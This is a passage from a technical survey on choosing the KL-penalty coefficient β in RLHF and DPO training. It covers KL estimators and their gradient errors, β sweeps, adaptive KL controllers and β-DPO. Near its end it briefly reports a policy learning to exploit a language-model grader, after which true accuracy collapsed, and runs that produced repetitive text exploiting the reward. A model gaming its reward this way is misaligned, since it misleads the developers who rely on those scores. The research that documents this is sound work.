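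$$k_1=u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12u^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-u}-1+u.$$

The expected value of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, so k1 is unbiased. But it is noisy, and it is negative for any response to which the reference policy assigns a higher probability than the policy does. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, note that even the average over a sample can be negative, although the divergence cannot. They propose an unbiased estimator that is never noisier than k1.

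k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased. k3 adds e^(−u) − 1 to k1. Since e^(−u) is π_ref/π, its average over the policy's responses is 1, so the added term averages to zero. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise.

Schulman tested the three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives errors as multiples of the true divergence.

| | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
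|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k3 can have a much higher variance than k1, although it looks like the best choice on these figures. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the sampling distribution is much narrower than the reference. The true divergence is 1.13, and k1 has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The variance of k3 is infinite, and its measured standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 27 in four repeats with 10,000 samples each. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the variance of k3 is finite if the policy can still produce every response the reference can, but it can still be huge. If a response is a million times less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about a million in the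 rare cases when the policy samples it.

### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

A change in the policy's parameters affects the KL divergence in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response. For any unbiased estimate k, the gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

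Most code computes only one of the gradient's two terms. If a developer adds βk to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and returns the first term. If the developer subtracts βk from the reward, the algorithm treats k as a constant and returns the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Liu and colleagues derive the effect on each estimator. Their derivations use the fact that ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

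The reference policy is constant, so ∇k1 equals ∇log π, which has an expected value of zero. When k1 is used as a loss, it therefore doesn't move the policy towards the reference on average, and only adds noise in proportion to β. When k1 is used in the reward, it gives the average of u∇log π. This is the whole KL gradient, because the only term left out is the expected value of ∇log π, which is zero.

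The gradient of k2 is u∇log π, so k2 gives exactly the right gradient when used as a loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. When k2 is used in the reward, it gives the average of ½u²∇log π, which is not the KL gradient.

For k3, ∇k3 is (1 − e^(−u))∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and e^(−u) turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference policy's:

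$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi).$$

When k3 is used as a loss, it penalises KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Putting k3 in the reward gives only the remainder of the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), which is ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

Tang and Munos point out that k3 regularises by accident when used as a loss. All of the regularisation comes from the term e^(−u) − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased, but it multiplies the expected gradient by λ.

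Even so, k3 is commonly used in the loss, including in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues trace this choice to Schulman's post, which is about estimating the divergence's value, often just to monitor training.

### One gradient by hand

In the two-response example, the reference policy picks each response half the time. The policy's parameter is the log-odds of the better response, so when the policy picks that response 90% of the time, ∇log π is 0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse one. The log-ratios are then log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609.

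With k1 in the reward, the expected gradient of the penalty is

$$0.9(0.588)(0.1)+0.1(-1.609)(-0.9)=0.198.$$

With k3 in the loss, 1 − e^(−u) replaces the log-ratio. It is 0.444 for the better response and −4 for the worse one, so the gradient is

$$0.9(0.444)(0.1)+0.1(-4)(-0.9)=0.400.$$

The same calculation for all six combinations gives:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
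| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Training subtracts β times these numbers, so a positive number moves the policy back toward the reference and a negative one moves it further away. When k2 and k3 are in the reward, they move the policy away because both are largest for the response that the policy has made rare, and subtracting them from the reward makes that response even rarer.

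Using k3 in the loss gives a gradient error of 0.202β. If the better response has a reward 1 higher, the gradient of expected reward is 0.09, so the error is about 2% of the reward gradient at β = 0.01, 22% at β = 0.1 and more than 200% at β = 1. At β = 0.3, the two methods update the policy in opposite directions: k1 in the reward raises the better response's probability from 90%, while k3 in the loss lowers it.

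The two versions also have different optimal policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum under the swapped divergence as βπ_ref/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a reward difference of 1, an original calculation gives:

| β | Better response, k1 in the reward | Better response, k3 in the loss | β at which k1 would match k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 0.19 |
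| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 10 |

At β = 0.1, k3 in the loss regularises this policy as strongly as k1 in the reward would at β = 0.33. In other cases, k3 in the loss regularises less strongly than k1 in the reward at the same β, so no fixed factor converts one β into the other. For example, if the reference policy gives the better response only once in 1,000 attempts, then at β = 0.2 the optimal policy gives it 13% of the time with k1 in the reward and 80% of the time with k3 in the loss.

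### Penalties on single tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Because each token influences the ones after it, the full gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Code that computes a separate loss for each token uses only that token's own log-ratio. If a response has two tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.5, the full gradient weights the first token by 1, while the token-level loss weights it by 0.5.

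Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single choice when they prove that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward. Their result therefore covers code that squares the response's total log-ratio, but not code that squares each token's log-ratio and adds up the squares.

### Experiments on mathematics problems

Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) all tested these predictions with language models. Their main experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check, and none of the three papers used human preferences.

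| | Models | β |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.001 in the main comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion | 0.5 |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion; Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 |

The evidence is clearest for k1 in the loss. Liu and colleagues found that the smaller model trained almost exactly as it did without a penalty, while the larger one drifted further from the reference policy late in training than it did without one. Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable for Qwen at two of the four values of β, including β = 1, and for Llama at every value except 0.1. More noise at larger β would explain the Qwen runs, but the Llama runs do not follow such a simple pattern.

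Putting k3 in the reward was worse. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, training collapsed partly or completely for both models at every β. This is expected, because the penalty can push the policy away from the reference.

In practice, the most important choice is between a correct gradient and k3 in the loss, since both train stably. Tang and Munos found that the two gave similar rewards at a given KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of the divergence to be nearly equal. In the two-response example, the gradients differ by only 0.1% when the policy picks the better response 52% of the time. A β of 0.001 also makes any difference between the penalties small.

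They then tried a case where the policies start far apart, training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. The full gradient for whole responses reduced it fastest.

Shah and colleagues found larger differences with rewards. They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, then tested the models on other mathematics problems and on college-level science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Qwen, the percentages of correct answers were:

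| β | MATH500, k1 in the reward | MATH500, k3 in the loss | Biology, k1 in the reward | Biology, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 51.7 | 42.5 |
| 0.3 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| 1 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 22.5 | 21.2 |

At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward had an average relative advantage of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science for Qwen. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

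Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage of k1 in the reward to its unbiased gradient, but part of it may come from a weaker effective penalty. Scores fell as β rose, so any weaker penalty would have looked better. At β = 0.05, k3 in the loss scored 61.3% on MATH500 and 52.5% on biology, almost the same as the 61.4% and 51.7% for k1 in the reward at β = 0.1. The comparison does not show which version gives the better model at the same distance from the reference policy.

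They also put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for k1 and k3. For k3 in the two-response example, the two terms, −0.202 and 0.400, add up to the correct 0.198. At β = 0.1, this change raised k3's biology score at 150 steps from 44% to 59%. So the gradient matters, but this result too could come from a change in either its strength or its direction.

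Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared k2 and k3 as losses. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference and rewards varied less, but the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 31.4% with k3. Without a penalty, it reached 41.4%. They also compared the estimators at equal β rather than at equal KL divergence.

So k3 in the loss seems to have been the weaker penalty in one set of experiments and the stronger one in the other. Either result is possible in the two-response calculations, and small samples may also explain the difference. If a policy picks the better response 99% of the time, 92% of batches of eight don't include the worse one. In those batches, k3's pull is 28% weaker than k1's, but its average over all batches is far stronger because most of its pull comes from responses that training rarely samples.

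### Samples from an older policy

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch, or generate responses on one set of machines while training on another. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old, so their average no longer represents the current policy's responses. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 then estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

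The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by π/π_old. Suppose the older policy produced the better response 80% of the time and the current one produces it 90%. The worse response makes up 20% of the samples but should count as only 10%. Without the correction, the gradient for k1 in the reward is 0.337 instead of 0.198, so the penalty is 70% too strong.

PPO already weights the reward by the ratio π/π_old, so a penalty included in the reward is weighted too. Liu and colleagues found that code that puts the penalty in the loss often omits this ratio. They propose replacing that loss term with the factor that multiplies ∇log π in its gradient, which is u for k2 and 1 − e^(−u) for k3. The developer can then weight this factor by π/π_old and limit extreme ratios, as PPO does for rewards. The factor has to be recalculated after each update because the policy has changed.

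Using k1 in the loss is harmful when the samples come from an older policy, because its expected gradient is zero only over the current policy's own responses. Minimising log π on older samples lowers the probability of the older policy's responses, so each update on the same batch moves the current policy further from the older one. When Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch, Qwen's training collapsed at every β they tried with k1 in the loss, but remained stable with k1 in the reward.

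They also trained two Qwen models, one on mathematics and the other on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using β = 0.005 and samples up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, even though both give biased gradients in this setting.

### The same β in different code

GRPO's reward scaling also makes the effective β vary from prompt to prompt, even when the developer keeps the nominal β fixed. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL penalty in the loss. If four of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by it increases the reward difference from 1 to 2, which has the same effect as halving β. If only one of the eight answers is correct, the effective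 β is about a third of the nominal one.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can shrink the effective β much more when the rewards are learned from human comparisons, because a reward model may give several responses nearly identical scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses score either 0.99999 or 1.00001. The division turns a difference of 0.00002 into one of 1.73, which cuts the effective β by a factor of about 87,000. Liu and colleagues suggest a lower limit on the standard deviation, such as 0.1. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before any rescaling also preserves the balance that β sets between them.

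A developer who copies β = 0.1 from a published recipe therefore also needs to copy the estimator, its place in the reward or the loss, the treatment of older samples, and the reward scaling. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular training libraries. When the code differs, runs are better compared by the KL divergence they reach than by β. Some controllers adjust β to reach a chosen KL divergence.

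These results may not carry over to human preferences. A weaker penalty mostly raised scores on mathematics problems with a reliable checker, but with a learned reward, the same accidental weakening could let the policy move past the point where true quality starts to fall.

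## Choosing a fixed β

With a learned reward, a developer has to experiment to find how far the policy can move before true quality falls. Theoretical results show whether to raise or lower β as the data change, but the formulas contain quantities that nobody can measure before training.

### How β should depend on the data

The most explicit formula follows from the bound that Huang and colleagues prove for their mixed chi-squared and KL penalty. Balancing its bias term against its over-optimisation term gives, up to constants,

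$$\beta\approx V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{C\,n}}.$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match. R is the largest possible reward, V bounds differences in implicit reward, log|Π| measures the size of the policy class, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

β should be half as large if there are four times as many comparisons, because the reward estimates are then more reliable. It should also be half as large if C is four times as large, because the good policy is then further from the reference and a strong penalty reduces the reward more.

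The actual number the formula gives for β is much less useful. With 60,000 comparisons, C = 4 and log(|Π|/δ) = 100, it is 0.3 if R = 1 and V = 2, but 49 if R = 3 and V = 6. A developer rarely knows the range of the true reward, and C depends on a good policy that training has not yet found. Huang and colleagues prove that when the policy class comes from a set of bounded reward functions, one value of β works well against every comparison policy. They add that it is unclear how to select this value from data, because it depends on each policy's coverage and true reward.

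Someone who tuned β on 15,000 pairs and now has 60,000 could start the next search at half the old value. The search is still necessary because this rule extrapolates from an upper bound for a different penalty.

### Running and reading a sweep

In a sweep, a developer trains several copies of the starting model, each with a different β, often spaced by factors of two to ten. At regular checkpoints, each copy answers the same held-out prompts, and a judge that played no part in training scores the answers. The judge can be a group of people, another language model or a gold reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a gold reward model to compare training methods.

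The developer measures the KL divergence on the same answers by summing the token log-ratios in each answer and averaging the sums. DPO on a fixed dataset never generates answers during training, so measuring its KL divergence requires generating them separately. Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL divergence closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

A useful plot shows judged quality against measured KL divergence, with one curve for each β. Measured KL is a better horizontal axis than β because β alone does not determine how far a policy moves. In DPO, β also changes the effective learning speed, as Kruzhilov showed.

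If the curves coincide, as Gao and colleagues found, β only determines how far along the curve each run gets. Stopping a weakly penalised run early would then work as well as choosing a larger β. If the curves separate, some values of β give better quality at the same KL distance. Lambert expects them to separate, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but may need more training steps. A developer who saves only the final models cannot tell which case applies.

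The best measured score is usually partly due to luck. If five settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will exceed the true score by 2.3 points on average. Repeating the leading settings with new seeds and prompts gives a fairer comparison.

If several settings remain tied, the one with the smallest KL divergence is the safer choice. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, strongly predicted how much of the earlier tasks it forgot (R² = 0.96).

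The same kind of plot can compare algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for its own algorithm and for PPO, then plotted a reward model's score against the final KL divergence. The two algorithms' smoothed curves were very similar on both Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. Because the scores came from a reward model, the gains in reward at a given KL divergence may differ from the gains in true quality.

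### What to report with β

Every reported β should be accompanied by the learning rate because the two interact. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tuned them together in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained every model at all nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and tried further combinations where the results looked promising.

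For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations differed by about 295 Elo points. Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and a gap this large means the better model should win 84.5% of the time. The best combination improved on the starting model by only 176 points, so a bad choice could leave the model worse than before DPO.

The best combination also depended on the type of benchmark. The best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges the answers, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on benchmarks with fixed answers. The best β was 0.01 on both, so reporting only β would have hidden this difference.

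Choosing settings by validation loss worked poorly, partly because the loss depends on β. For the smallest model, it selected the combination that performed worst on chat. Two judges ranked the nine shared combinations similarly for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98) but disagreed for the smallest model (−0.27). The best settings did not carry over reliably between model sizes or preference datasets, so tuning on a tiny model is a poor way to choose settings for a larger one. Shorter runs were more promising because rankings after 20–30% of training were already informative.

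Tuning settings one at a time can favour the values at which the search began. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) first tuned the learning rate at β = 0.2 on a paraphrase detection task, then varied β at the chosen learning rate. β = 0.2 performed best, by a modest margin, but the other values might have done better with learning rates tuned for them.

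Response length affects the choice of β because the KL divergence adds up over tokens, while a reward model usually gives the whole response one score. If the KL divergence is 0.1 per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is 1 for a 200-token response and 5 for a 1,000-token response, unless the code averages over tokens. Some judges also prefer longer responses, so part of an apparent gain in quality may come from length.

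Since only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy, a report of β should also give the reward scale. A simple measure of that scale is the standard deviation of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses.

### Sweeps with learned rewards

An early sweep showed that the best β depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 against reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4. With the smaller reward model, average performance across 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, training still worked at a smaller β and gave better results there.

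After pilot runs with β between 0.01 and 0.05, Ivison and colleagues chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. They explain the difference by saying that larger reward models are more resistant to over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues had also found. Another possible reason is reward scale. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise the rewards, so if the larger model's scores were less spread out, its best β would also have been lower. However, they found PPO fairly robust to differences in reward range, which makes this explanation less likely.

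On AlpacaEval 2, the lowest β gave the highest win rate, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. GPT-4 judges this benchmark and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the judge was not independent of the training signal. In a longer run with the larger reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving over three passes through the prompts, while mathematics accuracy peaked after one pass and the score on an instruction-following test peaked after half a pass. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen too small a β and trained for too long.

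In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a much larger benefit from reducing β. They trained a Qwen3 model to write stories by online DPO, in which the current policy generates each new pair of responses. A generative reward model, a language model that outputs its judgment as text, picked the better story. A separate gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the results. It matched 79% of held-out vote-based labels.

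The runs used β = 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. With a gap of 765 points on the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated policy should win about 99% of comparisons. The gold rating did not fall while the learned reward rose, so in these runs a smaller β did not reduce true quality while improving the proxy score.

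The KL measurements are less reliable than the ratings. The recorded values rose from 0.061 to 0.887 between the two peaks, but the analysis code smoothed them before saving, and some of the saved values were negative. Raychev and colleagues therefore do not use them to draw a precise frontier or identify a safe KL divergence.

The sweep may also exaggerate the effect of β, since longer training might have narrowed the gap. All runs ended at about the same step, and the policy at β = 0.1 reached a rating of 378 at its final step, above its peak among the checkpoints with KL measurements. A policy with a high gold rating can also write repetitively. In the main experiment, where the policy and reward model had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint opened with the same line.

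Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, found that an intermediate β gave the best result. His method, Selective-DPO, computes the DPO loss from the 40% of tokens on which the policy and the reference model differ most in the direction that training should correct. He trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 80,000 preference pairs.

| | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
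|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate | 18.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.15 | 7.34 | 7.28 | 7.19 | 7.06 |

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate of 22.5% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference in win rate between β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 could easily be chance. But both benchmarks rank the five values of β in the same order, which makes a peak around 0.01 to 0.02 more credible.

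For ordinary DPO, *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 19.2% at β = 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1, 8.3% at 0.3 and 6.6% at 0.8. Most of the decline occurs between 0.01 and 0.05, so a sweep that began at 0.05 would have made β look much less important.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the middle of three β values, 0.03, gave the best results after three rounds of training. But the experiment also changed the exploration weight, which controls how strongly the policy is encouraged to try uncertain responses, to keep the product of this weight and β constant. A smaller β therefore came with a larger exploration weight.

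### Why the best values cannot be compared directly

| | Training method | Range of β tried | β chosen or best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, smaller reward model | PPO | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ivison and colleagues, larger reward model | PPO | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.0325 |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Dong | Selective-DPO | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| *LSC-DPO* | DPO | 0.01 to 0.8 | 0.01 |
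| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.002 |

Three of the six values lie at the edge of the range tested, so the true optimum may lie beyond it. The studies also tested different ranges, and a study that did not test 0.002 cannot show that 0.01 is better.

Ivison and colleagues chose a β five times as large for PPO as for DPO, although they started from the same model and ran their pilot experiments on the same two datasets. β enters the two methods in different places, so there is no reason for the best values to match. Their DPO search also covered three learning rates, and they paired the chosen β with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

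β has a different meaning in Dong's setup because the reference model was not the starting model. The reference had 10 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the policy, so a larger β pulled the policy toward a stronger model instead of holding it near its starting point. With 1,280 pairs per update and two passes through the data, the policy received only about 125 updates. With smaller batches, it could move much further at the same β.

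The studies also measured success differently. Ivison and colleagues averaged scores over many abilities, some of which declined when the policy moved too far from the reference model. Raychev and colleagues used one model to judge stories, so they would not have detected a loss of mathematical ability. A smaller β looks better when the evaluation leaves out the abilities that the policy loses.

### Values in recent training reports

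For learned preferences, the values of β published in 2025 and 2026 come mostly from research experiments. For example, Raychev and colleagues used 0.02 by default in online DPO, and Mahadik and colleagues centred their grid for offline DPO on the same value. Such values are reasonable to include in a first sweep, along with at least one value several times smaller and one several times larger.

Many developers now omit the KL penalty when training with verifiable rewards, usually because it slows training and may not improve the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) cites the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

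*AGPO* (2026) supports that choice on mathematics. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. On the first attempt, the resulting models solved 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of MATH problems, and 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% of 2024 AIME problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the three settings did almost equally well. However, performance declined when training without a penalty continued for hundreds of updates, so removing the penalty made it more important to stop at the right time.

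A nonzero β can work best even when the reward is reliable. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) used PPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to play Crafter, a survival game that supplies its own reward, so the reward did not have to be estimated from human preferences. Of five values between 0.05 and 0.3, β = 0.1 worked best, and results were similar up to 0.2. At 0.05, the model came to plan only once, at the start of each game. At 0.3, it often attempted invalid actions. The penalty helped here by preserving a useful behavior from supervised training.

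Some training falls between the two categories. Raychev and colleagues trained some of their generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for matching the gold model's verdict. A program could check each verdict, but they kept a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.00003.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that removing the KL penalty risks reward hacking when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score. They replace it with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which favours solutions where small changes in the policy barely affect the reward. In their experiments on learned preferences, this gave a higher win rate than the KL penalty. They also show that reward hacking can occur in mathematics. In one run, a language model that could see the correct answers graded the solutions, and true accuracy collapsed once the policy learned to exploit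 the grader.

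## Adjusting β during training

A sweep selects one β for the whole run, but the scale of the reward and the speed at which the policy moves can both change during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead chose a target KL divergence in advance and used a controller to adjust β during training to reach it.

### Steering towards a KL target

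They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. Their controller measures the KL divergence at each step t, works out the relative error, and changes β slightly:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

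Suppose the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and multiplying by the gain of 0.1 gives a 2% increase in β. At a measured divergence of 6.6, β would rise by 1%. Because of the clip, β needs at least 35 steps to double, so one noisy measurement can't change it much.

In the original paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books. They set the controller's KL targets to 10 for cheerful continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. For summaries, they replaced the controller with a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

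The advantage of a KL target over a fixed β is that it does not depend on the scale of the reward. In the two-response example, a target of 0.1 leads to β = 1.06 and a policy that picks the better response 72% of the time. If every reward were doubled, the controller would double β and the policy would stay the same. Once β settles, the policy is optimal for the ordinary penalised objective at that β, so the controller changes how a developer specifies the trade-off but not the kind of solution.

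The same property can be a weakness. If the reward difference were only 0.1, a fixed β of 1.06 would leave the policy at 52%, close to the reference. The controller would instead cut β to 0.106 and return the policy to 72%. It raises the KL divergence to the target even when the reward difference is small, and if that difference is an error, it amplifies the error. The controller would also keep lowering β indefinitely if the target were unreachable, such as a target of 1 in this example, where the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.69.

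Later controllers differ mainly in how strongly they adjust β. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trains Llama 3.2 models with GRPO and multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20% from a target of 0.03. This takes β from its lower limit of 0.02 to its upper limit of 0.15 in five steps, where the 2019 rule would need about 100. Larger steps risk overshooting the target because the policy takes time to respond to a new β. *Pixelis* (2026), on visual reasoning, reduces that risk with a controller that also reacts to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. Its gains were chosen to keep overshoot below 10%, but they add three hyperparameters to tune.

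### Why many developers went back to a fixed β

Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers who still use a KL penalty have returned to a small static β. TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and the open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05.

One reason is probably that the controller never removed the need for tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched over starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. Lambert also notes in his book that researchers often add a regulariser to stabilise one experimental setup, then drop it in the next generation of models.

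For agents that use tools over many turns, the main source of instability has changed too. Lambert reports that it is now drift between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples. In the TMax recipe for terminal agents, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out.

The 2019 controller is still in use. PyTorch's `AdaptiveKLController` implements it, and *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) used it on Anthropic's dialogues, keeping the original gain and clip and setting the target to 0.1.

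### β-DPO: one coefficient per batch

Offline DPO does not measure the KL divergence during training, so it cannot use it to adjust β. It does compute a margin for every pair, and *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) uses these margins to set a new β for each batch.

"β-DPO: Direct Preference Optimization with Dynamic β" builds on an experiment with Pythia models trained on Anthropic's dialogues. On the original pairs, whose two responses are fairly similar, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. Replacing the rejected responses with ones from a small fine-tuned model made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart, and a larger β then helped.

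For each pair i, let M_i = β₀Δ_i be the implicit reward difference at a base coefficient β₀, usually 0.1. The rule is

$$\beta_{\rm batch}=\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0,$$

where M̄ is the batch average, α sets the strength of the adjustment, and M₀ is a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step. With α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1, a batch averaging 1.5 gets β = 0.13 and a batch averaging 0.5 gets β = 0.07. Because M₀ follows the data, β keeps returning to the neighbourhood of β₀, so a badly chosen β₀ stays badly chosen.

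Before each update, a filter keeps 80% of the batch, sampling each pair with a probability that follows a normal curve and falls as the pair's difference moves away from M₀. Very large differences suggest that the model has nothing left to learn from those pairs, and very negative ones suggest wrong labels.

Wu and colleagues prefer batches because the same formula applied to single pairs exaggerates outliers. When 40% of the pairs were easy, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 16.8% with a β for each pair and 34.9% with a β for each batch. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out a more basic fault in the formula, that it can make β negative. With the numbers above, β is negative for any pair whose M_i falls below −0.67. A negative β reverses the direction of training, so in the two-response example the policy would settle at M_i = −1.67, with the wrong response ranked first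 even though the labels are right. Averaging over 64 pairs makes a negative β much less likely but does not rule it out.

A larger β increases the gradient for some pairs, so it is not obvious that it makes an update more cautious, as Wu and colleagues say it does. A pair's gradient is proportional to βσ(−βΔ), which grows with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 and shrinks above that. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.13 increases the gradient by 18% for a pair with Δ = 5 and cuts it by 46% for a pair with Δ = 30. Within a batch, the rule therefore reduces the gradients of pairs the policy has already learned well and increases the rest.

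The results on Anthropic's dialogues, judged by GPT-4, separate the two parts of the method:

| Win rate | 410 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| Adaptive β only | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive β and filter | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

For the two smaller models, adapting β alone adds a point or less. Most of their improvement appears only when the filter is also used, and a filter could be used with a fixed β.

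### ε-DPO: a small step for each pair

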